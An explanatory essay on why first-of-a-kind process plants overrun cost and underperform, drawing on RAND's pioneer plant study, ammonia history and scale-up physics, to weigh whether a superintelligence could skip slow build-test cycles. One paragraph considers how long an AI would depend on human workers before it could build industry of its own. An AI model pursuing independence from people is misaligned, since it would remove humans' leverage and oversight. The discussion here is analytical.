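# First-of-a-kind plant failures, the scale-up gap, and whether a superintelligence could avoid them

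## Pioneer plants and the argument about superintelligence

A process plant is a factory that makes its product by changing materials physically or chemically, usually in a continuous flow. Oil refineries, ammonia works and ore smelters are process plants, but a car assembly line is not, since it mostly joins parts. A pioneer plant, or first-of-a-kind plant, is the first commercial-scale plant to use a new process or process steps. Pioneer plants usually cost more than their designers estimated and produce less than they planned.

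By 1978, cost estimates for plants that would make synthetic fuel from coal and shale had been climbing far faster than inflation for a decade, and nobody could say with confidence why. That year the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began studying the problem for the US Department of Energy. The study's second report, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), drew on some 400 items of data on each of 44 plants in the United States and Canada.

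Pioneer plants now also come up in an argument about artificial intelligence. Some writers expect a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks, including engineering design, to create new industries within a year or two. Others reply that even such an AI would have to build a plant, watch it go wrong and build again.

### What a plant consists of

A process step is a functional unit of a plant in which material changes physically or chemically. The plants in the RAND study had an average of 5.4 linked steps. To make ammonia, the raw material of most nitrogen fertiliser, a plant prepares a mixture of hydrogen and nitrogen in one step, compresses it in another, and passes it over a hot catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction) in another, where part of the gas becomes ammonia. A further step removes the ammonia.

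Only part of the gas reacts on each pass over the catalyst. The German chemist Fritz Haber's catalyst of 1909 produced a gas containing 8 per cent ammonia (Appl, 1997, *The Haber-Bosch Heritage*), which means that about 15 per cent of the incoming mixture had reacted. Haber sent the rest round again, topped up with fresh gas.

Designers track these flows with the heat and mass balance, the equations that account for all energy and material entering and leaving each process step. A plant making 30 tonnes of ammonia a day needs about 25 tonnes of nitrogen and 5 of hydrogen. The reaction gives off a little under a megawatt of heat, which the design must either use or remove. At 8 per cent ammonia, roughly 200 tonnes of gas must pass through the reactor every day. If the catalyst achieves only 6 per cent, the reactor, coolers and circulating pump must all handle about 30 per cent more gas for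 the same output. Merrow and colleagues note that the balances determine the size of all the equipment in a plant, so an error in one step becomes an error in the others. They asked each company whether it knew its balances from earlier plants, had calculated them from theory, or did not know them at all.

Design capacity, also called nameplate capacity, is the output that the designers meant the plant to reach.

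### From the laboratory to the commercial plant

Scale-up means moving a process from small to larger equipment. The textbook sequence is a laboratory, a pilot plant, a demonstration plant and then a commercial plant, though companies often skip a stage.

Ammonia production shows the sizes involved in scale-up. At the German chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch's laboratory tested more than 2,500 catalyst recipes in 6,500 runs by 1910, in reactors that held about 2 grams of catalyst each. The next reactors held about 1 kilogram, 500 times as much. The commercial plant at Oppau, designed for 30 tonnes of ammonia a day, started up in September 1913 and reached full capacity in 1914. Today, BASF's two ammonia plants in Ludwigshafen together make more than 2,000 tonnes a day, according to the company's *Fertilizer out of thin air*.

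A pilot plant is a small version of the future factory, built from the kinds of equipment that industry uses. *Scaling and Piloting of New Processes for Chemistry and Biotechnology*, from the German applied research institute Fraunhofer IGB, distinguishes it from an enlarged laboratory on this ground. Laboratory work can avoid much of what a factory has to do. *Scaleup Issues from Bench to Pilot* (Gertenbach and Cooper, 2009), which discusses plants that turn biomass into fuels and chemicals, lists materials handling, solid-liquid separation, stream recycling and waste treatment as matters that laboratory development often skims or ignores. In an ammonia plant, for example, argon enters with the nitrogen because both come from air. It does not react, so it accumulates in the recycled gas until it is removed. A chemist who passes each batch of gas over the catalyst only once will not meet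 this problem.

A demonstration plant is larger again, and is meant to limit the loss if the process disappoints. O'Reilly's *Demonstration Stage*, an extract from a textbook on scale-up, puts its typical capacity at 1 per cent of the full-scale plant's and its capital cost at 10 per cent. Each tonne of capacity therefore costs ten times as much as it would at full scale. That is a lot to pay for information, but less than losing the whole investment. Some demonstration plants sell their output, which blurs the line between them and commercial plants. But they are deliberately small, so the name "pioneer plant" belongs to the full-size plant that follows.

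Merrow and colleagues found that some firms were averse to any large jump in size without a pilot plant, while others were comfortable going straight from the laboratory bench to commercial scale. The plants they studied spent an average of 25 months in research and development, 14 in project definition (settling the site, layout and flows), 20 in detailed engineering, 24 in construction and 7 in start-up. Research and development ranged from zero to 170 months.

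During start-up, operators first run the equipment with air or water, then bring it to working temperature and pressure, and finally feed in the real materials. Design faults missed on paper usually appear at this stage, after the company has spent nearly all the money. Merrow and colleagues write that major process failures during start-up occur almost exclusively in pioneer plants.

### Build-test cycles

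A build-test cycle is one round of designing, building, running and correcting a physical system. Carl Bosch, who led BASF's ammonia project, described several in his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932).

The small laboratory reactors had given no special difficulty. In 1910 Bosch's team built two larger steel tubes, with walls about 30 millimetres thick, and as a precaution put them in a reinforced concrete chamber away from the rest of the works. Both burst after 80 hours. The team mainly suspected nitrogen, because published work described a brittle compound of nitrogen and iron, while hydrogen seemed harmless. But chemical analysis found no nitrogen in the damaged steel. Bosch, who had begun his career as a metallurgist, examined the metal under a microscope, a method then almost unknown in chemical engineering. The carbon-bearing crystals that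 give steel its strength had vanished from the inner wall. Hydrogen had diffused into the steel and turned the carbon into methane, which was trapped at high pressure and cracked the metal from within. Laboratory tests then showed that hot, compressed hydrogen eventually does this to all carbon steels.

After several failed attempts to find a resistant metal, the team split the wall's two jobs between separate parts. A thin lining of soft steel kept the gas in. A strong outer jacket held the pressure, and small holes in it let out the hydrogen that seeped through the lining. The first converter of this kind dates from March 1911, and it ran long enough to reveal another fault. Gas flames heated the jacket from outside, and over time the hot steel buckled and cracked, and a series of heavy explosions followed. So the team heated the converter from inside by burning a little of the hydrogen.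 That version ran under production conditions for more than ten years without a converter explosion.

The compressors needed their own rounds of testing and redesign. Early ones ran for at most half a day without stopping, and it took years of work to build ones that ran for six months. Larger size sometimes helped, because above a certain point the heat of the reaction made up for the converter's heat losses and the converter no longer needed continuous heating.

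### Which plants count as pioneers

Almost every new plant mixes old and new parts, so the label "pioneer" needs some care. Merrow and colleagues count new chemical conversion steps, new equipment, new feedstocks (raw materials) and large scale-ups of familiar units as unproven technology, so a plant with well-understood chemistry can still be a pioneer. NETL's *Technology Learning Curve (FOAK to NOAK)* (2012), a guideline from a US government energy laboratory, treats a plant as first-of-a-kind if it has one large, new, critical subsystem. A supplier that has built many coal gasification plants is building a first-of-a-kind plant again if it installs an untried membrane to separate oxygen from air. Experience also does not pass easily between companies. NETL classed one planned gasification plant as the second of its kind because its supplier had only one earlier project to learn from, although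 rivals had built at least four broadly similar plants.

An nth-of-a-kind plant is a later plant of the same design, built after engineers have found and fixed the early faults. There is no agreed value of n, but NETL says that analysts often use the fifth plant or a later one. *Toward improved cost guidelines for advanced low-carbon technologies* (Rubin, Berghout and colleagues, 2021) sets no number and treats a technology as mature when its cost levels off. Costs may rise before they fall, because the first plant can reveal a need for more components or more expensive ones. In such cases, NETL suggests that the plant where cost peaks may be the one to call first-of-a-kind.

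### Three meanings of failure

People say that a process "failed" in at least three situations, and the difference matters a great deal here.

Some processes cannot work. In 1900 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald offered BASF a method of making ammonia by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over heated iron wire at atmospheric pressure, and reported a yield of several per cent. That was far beyond equilibrium, the point at which ammonia breaks down as fast as it forms. A catalyst brings the gas to equilibrium sooner but cannot push it further, so no repair could have made the process work. BASF found the error in the data, and Ostwald withdrew the patent application. But such verdicts hold only for the conditions they assume. The physical chemist Walther Nernst concluded from measurements at 75 bar that a commercial ammonia process was not feasible. Appl thinks Nernst probably had in mind a plant that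 used its gas only once, a limitation that Haber's recycling loop removed.

Other processes work but cost too much. In the early 1980s the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg proposed making ammonia at much lower pressure, which would have saved compression energy. This was chemically possible, but by Appl's figures a plant making 1,350 tonnes of ammonia a day at 35 to 45 bar would need about 1,300 tonnes of the classic catalyst. Kellogg never brought the process to market.

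Bosch's converters belong to another group, processes that work only after repair. A process can move from this group into the expensive one, and Bosch recalled that the cost of repairing the exploding jackets threatened the economics of the whole project. But Merrow and colleagues point out that a first plant that performs poorly may still earn its owner a large return if the later plants run well.

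### The argument in four premises

The argument about superintelligence mainly concerns processes that work only after repair. It runs as follows:

1. New processes usually miss their cost or output targets in the first commercial plant.
2. Much of the miss comes from physical behaviour that the designers did not know of.
3. Much of that behaviour lies beyond what anyone could work out from existing knowledge, however well they reasoned.
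4. Learning it takes plants of nearly full size that run for long periods.

Therefore a superintelligence building new industry would also need repeated, slow build-test cycles.

The premises about missed targets and unknown behaviour describe the record of human designers. As evidence of unknown behaviour, Merrow (1986), in *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, traced the main troubles of plants that process solids to physical and mechanical difficulties more than to chemistry. The third premise is a claim about any designer, and it is easy to confuse with the second. Merrow and colleagues list remarks that people make after a plant has gone wrong, such as that everybody knew the material set like concrete, or that somebody had found the impurity in that feedstock in 1963. If such remarks are true, the designers did not know, but a designer who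 had read everything might have. Bosch's burst tubes are harder to classify, since the literature of 1910 pointed to the wrong gas as the cause. As for the long periods in the fourth premise, Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, found that innovative process plants typically take four or five years to overcome their basic performance problems.

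The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that product innovation has always required a long series of trials and corrections, and that no amount of superintelligence will suffice to simulate how material objects behave in the real world. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view and predicts that a superhuman reasoner would find ways around slow experiments. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. It criticizes people on all sides for thinking hard about how capable AI will become but very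 little about how hard particular technologies are to build.

The dispute matters to AI risk because it concerns how fast an AI could gain an industrial base that does not depend on people. An AI that needs human workers to run its power stations and chip factories has a practical reason to keep them alive and cooperative, whatever its aims. If new industry requires several build-test cycles that each take years, AI could still need those workers a decade or more after superintelligence arrives. On Cotra's timetable, that dependence might end almost at once.

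## Cost growth and performance shortfall: the record of pioneer plants

The main source for the claim that new processes usually miss their cost or output targets is RAND's 1981 study. An earlier RAND study, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), examined ten coal and shale energy projects. Companies went on to build four of the plants, and three of those performed poorly. Ten projects were too few to explain the poor performance or the rising cost estimates. For the 1981 study, Merrow and colleagues collected data on enough plants to use regression, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of several factors that best fits a measured outcome.

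### The plants in the sample

Too few synthetic fuel plants existed to study on their own, so RAND looked for similar plants in the chemical, oil and minerals industries. Thirty-four firms took part, including thirteen chemical companies and ten oil companies. Together they accounted for well over half of US chemical sales in 1978. Each firm paid to gather its own records, which took about six months and $10,000 per plant. The 44 plants in the study cost an average of $175 million in 1980 dollars, and most had started up within the previous six years.

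Firms chose which plants to offer for RAND's "Pioneer Plants Study". RAND asked for medium-sized or large plants with some technical change, preferably ones that handled liquids or solids, and asked firms not to pick a plant just because its cost or output had differed greatly from plan. It also included some ordinary plants as a baseline, and nine plants in the study had no new process steps.

### What the plants cost

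The study's measure of cost is the estimate ratio, the estimated cost divided by the actual cost. A ratio of 0.5 means the plant cost twice its estimate. Merrow and colleagues put every figure into 1980 dollars, replaced forecast inflation with actual inflation, and rescaled the estimate where the owner had changed the plant's planned capacity. They also subtracted from the actual cost any spending caused by strikes, bad weather, shortages or new regulations that came after the estimate. This left 106 usable estimates for 40 plants.

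| When the firm made the estimate | Error the industry expected | Average estimate ratio | Standard deviation | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | ±40% | 0.49 | 0.23 | 7 |
| Before project definition was complete | ±30% | 0.62 | 0.23 | 18 |
| At the end of project definition | ±20% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 30 |
| With engineering at least 30% complete | ±10% | 0.83 | 0.12 | 27 |
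| With engineering nearly complete | ±5% | 0.93 | 0.08 | 24 |

The average of 0.49 comes from only seven estimates that differ widely, so it is no more precise than "about half". The direction of the error is much more certain. Engineers expected their errors to fall evenly on both sides of the true cost, but the estimates were mostly too low. The lowest was less than 20 per cent of the actual cost, and the highest was only about 10 per cent above it.

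Before adjustment for outside events, the average estimate fell about 27 per cent short of the actual cost. Inflation, regulation, changes of plan and bad luck together explained only about a quarter of that shortfall. Managers in the 1970s commonly, and understandably, blamed inflation and regulation, and Merrow and colleagues began the study expecting new environmental rules to be a major cause. New rules did make plants more expensive, but estimators had anticipated most of them.

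The study's cost equation fits the remaining error with five measures:

estimate ratio = 1.12196 − 0.00297 × new technology − 0.02125 × impurities − 0.01137 × steps + 0.00111 × inclusiveness − *d* × project definition

- New technology is the percentage of the estimated capital cost that goes into technology with no previous commercial use.
- Impurities is a score from 0 to 5, given by the firm's engineers, for how much trouble the build-up of impurities caused during development.
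- Steps is the number of continuously linked process steps in the plant.
- Inclusiveness is the percentage of three items that the estimate covers: land, initial stocks (spare parts and catalysts, for example) and the cost of staff before the plant opens. Merrow and colleagues suspect that it really measures how detailed the estimate was.
- Project definition runs from 2 (fully defined) to 8 (undefined). It adds a score of 1 to 4 for how far engineering has progressed to the average of four further scores of 1 to 4, for the layout, the soil and groundwater, the environmental requirements, and the health and safety requirements.
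- The weight *d* is 0.06361 if the process is still in research and development, and 0.04011 if it has passed that stage.

Take a plant with 50 per cent of its capital in new technology, an impurity score of 4, six steps, one of the three inclusiveness items (33 per cent), a project definition score of 6 and a process still in development. The equation gives

1.122 − 0.149 − 0.085 − 0.068 + 0.037 − 0.382 = 0.475

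or about 0.48. A firm that estimated $100 million should therefore expect to pay about $210 million.

Poor project definition lowers the ratio most. If the firm finishes its development work and defines the project fully, and nothing else changes, the ratio rises to 0.78. The plant still costs the same, but the estimate is closer to that cost because the firm has surveyed the soil and drawn the pipes. Much of what the study calls cost growth is this kind of underestimate, which firms can correct without building anything. Most of the rest comes from the novelty of the process. For an equally well-defined six-step plant with no new technology or impurity problems, the equation gives a ratio of about 1.01.

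### What the plants produced

A process plant needs some time for repairs every year, so financial plans usually assume that it will produce 85 to 95 per cent of its design capacity. RAND measured each plant's average output in the seventh to twelfth months after start-up, when early troubles should be over. Across the 43 plants with usable records, the average was 72 per cent of design capacity. Twenty-two fell below 85 per cent, and nearly a quarter ran at less than half of design capacity. The owners permanently lowered the official capacity of many plants in this last group, and most reported losing money.

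Low output in the early years is expensive even if the plant later recovers. Merrow and colleagues calculated the oil price that a hypothetical $1.6 billion shale oil plant would need to earn its owner a 15 per cent return. The price is less than $40 a barrel if the plant runs at 85 per cent of design capacity, and more than $60 at 50 per cent. If the plant runs at 30 per cent for three years and then at 90 per cent for the next seventeen, the owner still needs more than $50.

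In the study, the nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 per cent of design capacity, while the rest averaged 66 per cent. The fifteen plants that mainly processed solids averaged 49 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the 28 liquid and gas plants. Only two of the solids plants reached 85 per cent.

The output equation has four variables:

output (% of design capacity) = 85.77 − 9.69 × new steps + 0.33 × balances − 4.12 × waste − 17.91 if the plant processes solids

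*New steps* is the number of process steps that contain technology never before used commercially. *Balances* is the percentage of the heat and mass balances that the firm knew from earlier plants. *Waste* is a score from 0 to 5 for how much difficulty waste handling caused in development. The *solids* term applies if the main raw material or product is a solid.

A solids plant with three new steps, a quarter of its balances known from earlier plants and a waste score of 3 comes out at

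85.77 − 29.07 + 8.25 − 12.36 − 17.91 = 34.68

or about 35 per cent of design capacity.

The number of new steps predicts output much better than the share of capital spent on them (the correlations are −0.67 and −0.33). This makes sense when a plant's steps are linked, since a cheap new unit that jams can stop production just as an expensive one can. The total number of steps doesn't improve the prediction once the equation includes the number of new ones, which suggests that proven steps rarely cause serious trouble. Large plants did no worse than small ones.

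New steps alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in output, and adding the balances raised this to 80 per cent, which surprised the researchers. Merrow and colleagues think the variable may partly reflect where in the plant the new steps sit. If the last of ten steps is new, the firm can know nearly everything upstream of it from experience, but if the first is new, every later unit receives a stream nobody has measured. The balances also account for much of the poor performance of solids plants. Firms knew 69 per cent of them from experience in the average liquid or gas plant and only 26 per cent in the average solids plant. By the equation's weights, that difference corresponds to about 14 points of output, compared with 18 for the solids term. The study cannot show how much of the missing 14 points a better designer could recover by calculation.

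Merrow and colleagues noticed that firms often introduced several new steps in one plant when they could have introduced each separately.

### How far to trust the equations

The cost equation accounts for 83 per cent of the variation in its sample, and the output equation for 90 per cent. Both figures are unusually high for industrial data, and there are good reasons not to take them at face value.

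Firms volunteered information on 58 plants, and RAND dropped fourteen because key data were missing. Firms with complete records may well manage their projects better than average, which would make the sample look too good. But RAND had asked for innovative plants and for plants that handled solids and liquids, which would make the sample look worse than new plants in general. The net effect of these biases is unknown, so 72 per cent is a poor guide to the average new plant. The data are more useful for comparing plants within the sample.

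The way the researchers chose their variables is a more serious problem. They had some 400 items to choose from, tried many combinations and kept the ones that fitted best. With 43 plants, a search like that will turn up some good fits by luck, and the reported significance levels make no allowance for it. The 106 cost estimates are also not independent, since up to five of them may concern the same plant and share the same final cost. And when the engineers scored their plants for impurity and waste trouble, they already knew how the plants had turned out. An engineer whose plant had just had a year of waste problems would probably not score waste handling at 1. Merrow and colleagues partly address this by having engineers score projects still in development, where different engineers rarely disagreed by more than one point. That shows that the score is consistent, but hindsight could still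 have affected the original scores.

The linear equation gives unrealistic results at the extremes. For a liquid plant with no new steps, no waste problems and every balance known, it gives 119 per cent of design capacity. Plants do sometimes exceed their design capacity, but not routinely by a fifth. For a solids plant with six new steps, a waste score of 5 and no balances known, it gives −11 per cent. The researchers tried logarithmic and other curved forms, but none fitted their data better.

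Most importantly, the study did not test its equations on new plants. The output equation's estimates are within ten percentage points of actual output for about three-quarters of the plants, but the equation was fitted to those same plants. Merrow and colleagues advised firms to refit the equations to their own past projects before relying on them. Two years later, Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983) explained how to apply the published equations to a single new plant, which is a much more demanding use.

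The direction of each effect is therefore more reliable than its size. The group averages alone, without any equation, give good support for the claim that a solids plant with several new steps will probably run far below its nameplate capacity. The estimate that each new step lowers performance by 9.69 points is not well supported.

The study found no relation between a firm's pilot plants and either cost growth or output, but missing data hampered this part of the analysis. A real benefit could also have been hidden because firms tend to pay for a pilot plant when they expect trouble, so the processes with pilots were probably the harder ones.

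### Ramp-up curves and later databases

The best-known later evidence comes from the metallurgical engineer Terry McNulty, who in 1998 plotted the ramp-up (the climb from first production towards design capacity) of 41 metallurgical and chemical plants. He grouped them into four curves, from Series 1 (successful) to Series 4 (poor). *The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2025), by Hatch, an engineering firm that sells help with start-ups, lists the traits of each group. Series 1 plants used mature technology and had detailed pilot testing. Series 2 plants had at least one weakness, such as prototype equipment, unrepresentative test samples or carelessly engineered materials handling. Series 3 plants also had poorly understood raw materials or rushed design and construction. Series 4 plants had prototype equipment in two or more critical units, or poorly understood process chemistry.

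*Plant Ramp-Up Profiles an Update with Emphasis on Process Development* (McNulty, 2014) expanded the collection to 81 cases and drew a faster curve from the best 23, partly to warn owners against undue pessimism. *McNulty Curves* (MacKinnon, Mackey and McNulty, 2026) puts the total at about 140, of which about half followed Series 1 and the other half failed to reach design capacity in a reasonable time. That split is close to RAND's 22 out of 43, although the two studies cover different plants and use different criteria.

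McNulty sorted the plants by how they performed and then tabulated what they had in common, which weakens the curves as evidence. Anyone who knows that a plant failed can usually find a pilot test that it skipped. A single weakness is enough to put a plant in Series 2, so many successful plants might also qualify if someone looked hard enough. Most of the cases also come from long-established metals. Verbaan, in *Industry Track Record in Ramping-up Critical Mineral Projects*, notes that projects for newer materials such as lithium and rare earths have few earlier plants to be compared with.

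Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy founded by Edward Merrow, who led the RAND study, has a far larger database than RAND's, with more than 1,000 commercial projects that used first-of-a-kind technology. IPA's *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry* reports that start-up takes longer and output falls further below expectations as the number of new steps rises, which matches RAND's main result. It also lists solid raw materials and recycle streams as sources of trouble. IPA's findings on pilot plants differ from RAND's. Above a certain number of linked steps, firms that skipped an integrated pilot plant (one that runs all the steps together) had major problems or outright failures.

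IPA sells workshops on this subject and publishes few of the underlying numbers, so outsiders cannot check the finding. If anything, the published picture seems too optimistic, because the average start-up times leave out plants that never reached steady operation and so have no completed start-up to measure.

The evidence on combining proven steps in new ways is mixed. Such combinations had no clear effect on output in RAND's sample, but the undated *New Technology White Paper*, which covers a large set of innovative process projects, calls it "clearly wrong" to regard them as no innovation at all.

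RAND later studied much bigger projects in *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988), which covers 52 civilian projects that each cost at least $500 million. Kubic (2014), in *Construction Cost Growth for New Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities*, tabulates the cost data for 47 of them. These 47 projects cost an average of 1.88 times the estimate made at the start of detailed design. The sixteen process plants among them averaged 1.67 times the estimate, and ranged from just under it to 3.22 times.

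The 1988 results complicate the 1981 findings. Projects with first-of-a-kind technology had average cost growth of 42 per cent, but the best single predictor of cost growth was how much trouble a project had with regulation, which the 1981 study had found to be minor. The samples probably explain the difference, since the 1981 plants were private industrial projects, while the 1988 set included nuclear power stations, transport works and publicly owned projects. Large projects can therefore overrun badly without any new technology, so a big overrun on a pioneer plant is weak evidence that the process behaved unexpectedly, and low output is better evidence.

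Many of the 1981 plants had only a year of records, so this evidence gives little indication of how long the trouble lasts. *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* covers continuous steel casting plants when the process was new. The median time from the first good piece of steel to regular production at full capacity was 30 months, and six years was not unusual for an expensive plant.

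### Low bids, optimism and bad management

Another possible explanation for this record is that the processes hold no great surprises and firms approve projects on unrealistically optimistic estimates.

Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Suppose a firm considers many plants, each of which would really cost $100 million. Its estimates are unbiased, with half at $70 million and half at $130 million. If the firm builds only the plants estimated to cost less than $100 million, every plant it builds overruns by 43 per cent, and the average ratio of estimated to actual cost is 0.70. With estimates of $90 million and $110 million the ratio would be 0.90, so the apparent bias grows with uncertainty. Quirk and Terasawa (1986), in *Sample Selection and Cost Underestimation Bias in Pioneer Projects*, proved a general version of this result and offered it as an explanation of the overruns that RAND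 had found. An earlier version, *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1984), adds that item-by-item estimates also tend to be too low because they leave out the value of information.

This is a good argument, and RAND's cost data cannot rule it out. Early estimates and new technology bring more uncertainty, so selection alone would produce much of the pattern in the table above. Selection explains the errors in later estimates less well. Merrow and colleagues say that the decision to pay for a full design normally amounts to a decision to build, so estimates made after that point filter out few projects, yet they still came in 17 and then 7 per cent low. Selection also does little to explain the output shortfalls. Firms assumed 85 to 95 per cent of design capacity for practically every plant, so they can hardly have been choosing the plants whose output forecasts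 happened to be the most optimistic.

Ordinary optimism probably explains part of the remainder. Merrow and colleagues describe an "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome", in which a plant on an imaginary site always seems to cost less than one in any real town. When the details are vague, people can fill the gaps with hopeful assumptions without having to defend them.

Some of the low estimates were deliberate. People who develop a process want to sell it, and the firms in the study distrusted their figures enough to redo them. In several cases managers also rejected an estimate as too high and sent it back. The estimators then cut the allowance for surprises and made their assumptions more optimistic, and the new figure was usually even less accurate. Merrow and colleagues excluded the estimates they knew managers had cut, so their averages understate how low the figures in circulation were. Kubic also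 excluded deliberate underestimation, so neither study measures how much it contributes to the overrun on a typical plant.

However, chemical and oil companies commonly demanded an after-tax return of 25 to 40 per cent a year before building a plant with unproven technology. By requiring such a high return, they allowed for some disappointment, even if their official cost estimates remained too low.

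The effects of bad management are harder to separate from those of bad luck with a process. RAND asked about the project manager's authority, staff turnover and the experience of key people, and found no relation to outcomes strong enough to use. Those are crude measures of management, so the result is only weak evidence that management doesn't matter. Kubic compared plants that turn natural gas into liquid fuel. One of them, the Escravos plant in Nigeria, was estimated at $1.7 billion in 2005, and by 2014 the figure was $10 billion. Yet after corrections for inflation and location, all but one of the plants cost within 30 per cent of what their size would predict. Kubic reasons that different contractors would make different mistakes, so such consistent costs point to poor first estimates rather than bad management. He calls this speculation, and several of the costs he used were estimates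 for unfinished plants.

Hatch and IPA both put much of the blame on people. Hatch's *Part 5 The ramp up series Beyond the curves* (2026) says that a quarter of ramp-ups still fail, that plants with novel processes have started up well after rigorous piloting, and that plants with proven technology have failed through poor preparation. Both firms sell services to fix these problems, but the claim fits McNulty's lists. It also conflicts less with the physical explanation than it seems to, because the lapses on those lists are mostly failures to find something out, such as how the raw material varies or what the chemistry does. A careless firm faces the same process as a careful one but learns about it only after building the plant.

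Nickel plants offer something close to a controlled comparison. High-pressure acid leaching dissolves nickel and cobalt out of ore with hot acid. According to *The rise and rise of Indonesian HPAL*, by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, western firms' plants took five years or more on average to reach capacity. The Metallurgical Corporation of China did no better at first, and its Ramu plant in Papua New Guinea took six years. The same company's engineers then used a very similar process design for a plant on Obi Island in Indonesia, which reached its nameplate capacity in twelve months. Much of the difference must come from what they learned at Ramu, but not all of it, because the Obi site was already producing nickel.

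## Similarity: why a large plant does not behave like its small model

The engineers who designed the nickel plant on Obi Island could learn from a full-size plant that was already running. The designers of a pioneer plant usually have only laboratory equipment and perhaps a pilot plant, from which they must predict how something a thousand times larger will behave. The chemistry is the same at both sizes, but flow, mixing and heat removal all change with size, and by different amounts.

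### Dimensionless numbers

A dimensionless number is a combination of measured quantities whose units cancel. The simplest is a ratio of two lengths, such as a tank's height divided by its width, which has the same value in metres and in feet. Three others matter in most process plants.

- The Reynolds number is speed × length ÷ kinematic viscosity (a fluid's viscosity divided by its density). It compares the momentum of a flow with the friction inside the fluid. At low values the fluid moves in smooth layers, and at high values it is turbulent, meaning full of eddies.
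- The Froude number is speed ÷ √(gravity × length). It compares the momentum of a flow with the pull of gravity, and it governs waves.
- The Damköhler number is the time that flow or mixing takes, divided by the time that the reaction takes. If it is far below 1, the ingredients mix before they react much. If it is far above 1, they react before they have mixed.

The Buckingham pi theorem explains why such numbers are useful. If a law relates *n* physical quantities, and *k* independent units are enough to measure them all, then the law can be written as a relation among only *n* − *k* dimensionless numbers. This holds even if nobody knows the law.

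The power needed to turn a stirrer in a tank depends on the stirrer's diameter and speed, the liquid's density and viscosity, and gravity. Including the power, that makes six quantities measured in three basic units (kilograms, metres and seconds), so the relationship among them can be reduced to one among three dimensionless numbers. These are the Reynolds number, the Froude number and the power number, which is power ÷ (density × speed³ × diameter⁵), with the speed in turns per second. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the five original variables would take 100,000 runs, while testing ten values each of the Reynolds and Froude numbers takes 100.

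Predicting a plant's behavior from a model depends on the same theorem. A small model and a large plant are similar if they have the same values of all the dimensionless numbers that matter, including the ratios that describe their shape. A small stirrer that is similar to a large one must have the same power number, so engineers can predict the large stirrer's power from a single measurement of the small one's.

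The theorem works only if the list of quantities is complete, and someone has to draw up that list. Bosch's team at BASF had no reason to include the rate at which hydrogen removes carbon from steel, and dimensional analysis could not have identified it for them.

### Why the numbers conflict

Similarity is easy to achieve when only one dimensionless number matters. The pressure lost to friction in a long, smooth pipe depends only on the Reynolds number, so a test with water in a narrow pipe can predict the loss for oil in a wide one.

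Ships are harder to model because a hull loses energy both to waves (the Froude number) and to friction (the Reynolds number). If a 100-metre ship moves at 10 metres per second, a 10-metre model must move at 3.2 metres per second (√10 times slower) to match its Froude number, but at 100 metres per second (ten times faster) to match its Reynolds number in the same water. The model can match both only in a fluid with a kinematic viscosity 10 × √10, or about 32, times lower than water's. Mercury's is only about nine times lower, but liquid helium's is low enough at four degrees above absolute zero.

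Chemical reactions add another constraint, because a reaction at a given temperature takes as long in a factory as in a flask. If an engineer makes a stirred tank ten times larger in every direction and keeps the liquid the same, the stirrer has to turn 100 times more slowly to match the small tank's Reynolds number, 3.2 times more slowly to match its Froude number, and at the original speed to match its Damköhler number. The stirrer can turn at only one speed, so at least two of the three numbers will change.

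### A stirred tank enlarged tenfold

A common choice is to keep the stirring power per cubic metre constant. In turbulent flow the power number hardly changes, so power rises with speed³ × diameter⁵. Volume rises with diameter³, so power per volume rises with speed³ × diameter². To keep that constant, the speed must be proportional to diameter to the power −2/3. The table compares a 10-litre laboratory tank of a watery liquid with a 10-cubic-metre tank of the same shape. The large tank has 10 times the diameter, so its stirrer turns at 0.22 times the speed (10 to the power −2/3). The other changes follow from the speed.

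| Quantity | Varies with | Change | 10-litre tank | 10 m³ tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stirrer speed | diameter^(−2/3) | × 0.22 | 500 turns a minute | 108 turns a minute |
| Time to mix the whole tank | 1 ÷ speed | × 4.6 | 3.5 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Speed of the stirrer's tip | speed × diameter | × 2.2 | 2.0 m/s | 4.4 m/s |
| Reynolds number | speed × diameter² | × 22 | 50,000 | 1.1 million |
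| Wall area per volume | 1 ÷ diameter | × 0.1 | 17 m² per m³ | 1.7 m² per m³ |

The loss of wall area is often the most serious of these, because many tanks lose their heat through the wall to a jacket of cooling water. Suppose a reaction gives off 50 kilowatts per cubic metre, and each square metre of wall passes 500 watts for every degree by which the contents are hotter than the jacket. The small tank needs a difference of about 6 degrees and the large one needs 58. If the contents must stay at 70 °C, the large tank's jacket must be at 12 °C, which is colder than most cooling water in summer. If the jacket is any warmer, the contents heat up, the reaction speeds up and gives off more heat, and the temperature may rise out of control. Operators can avoid this by adding an ingredient slowly, but a step that took one hour in the laboratory may then take ten.

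Sometimes the same effect helps, as it did with Bosch's larger ammonia converters, which had less wall for each cubic metre of gas.

Slower mixing can change what the plant makes. Suppose A and B quickly form the product, which then reacts with more B over about ten seconds to form waste. The operator adds B at one point in a tank full of A. In the small tank, B spreads out in 3.5 seconds, which gives a Damköhler number of 0.35 for the waste reaction, so most of the B reacts with A before it can react with the product. In the large tank the number is 1.6, and B uses up the A near the inlet and then reacts with the product. The same recipe therefore makes more waste in the large tank, and the downstream separation units receive a stream they were not designed for.

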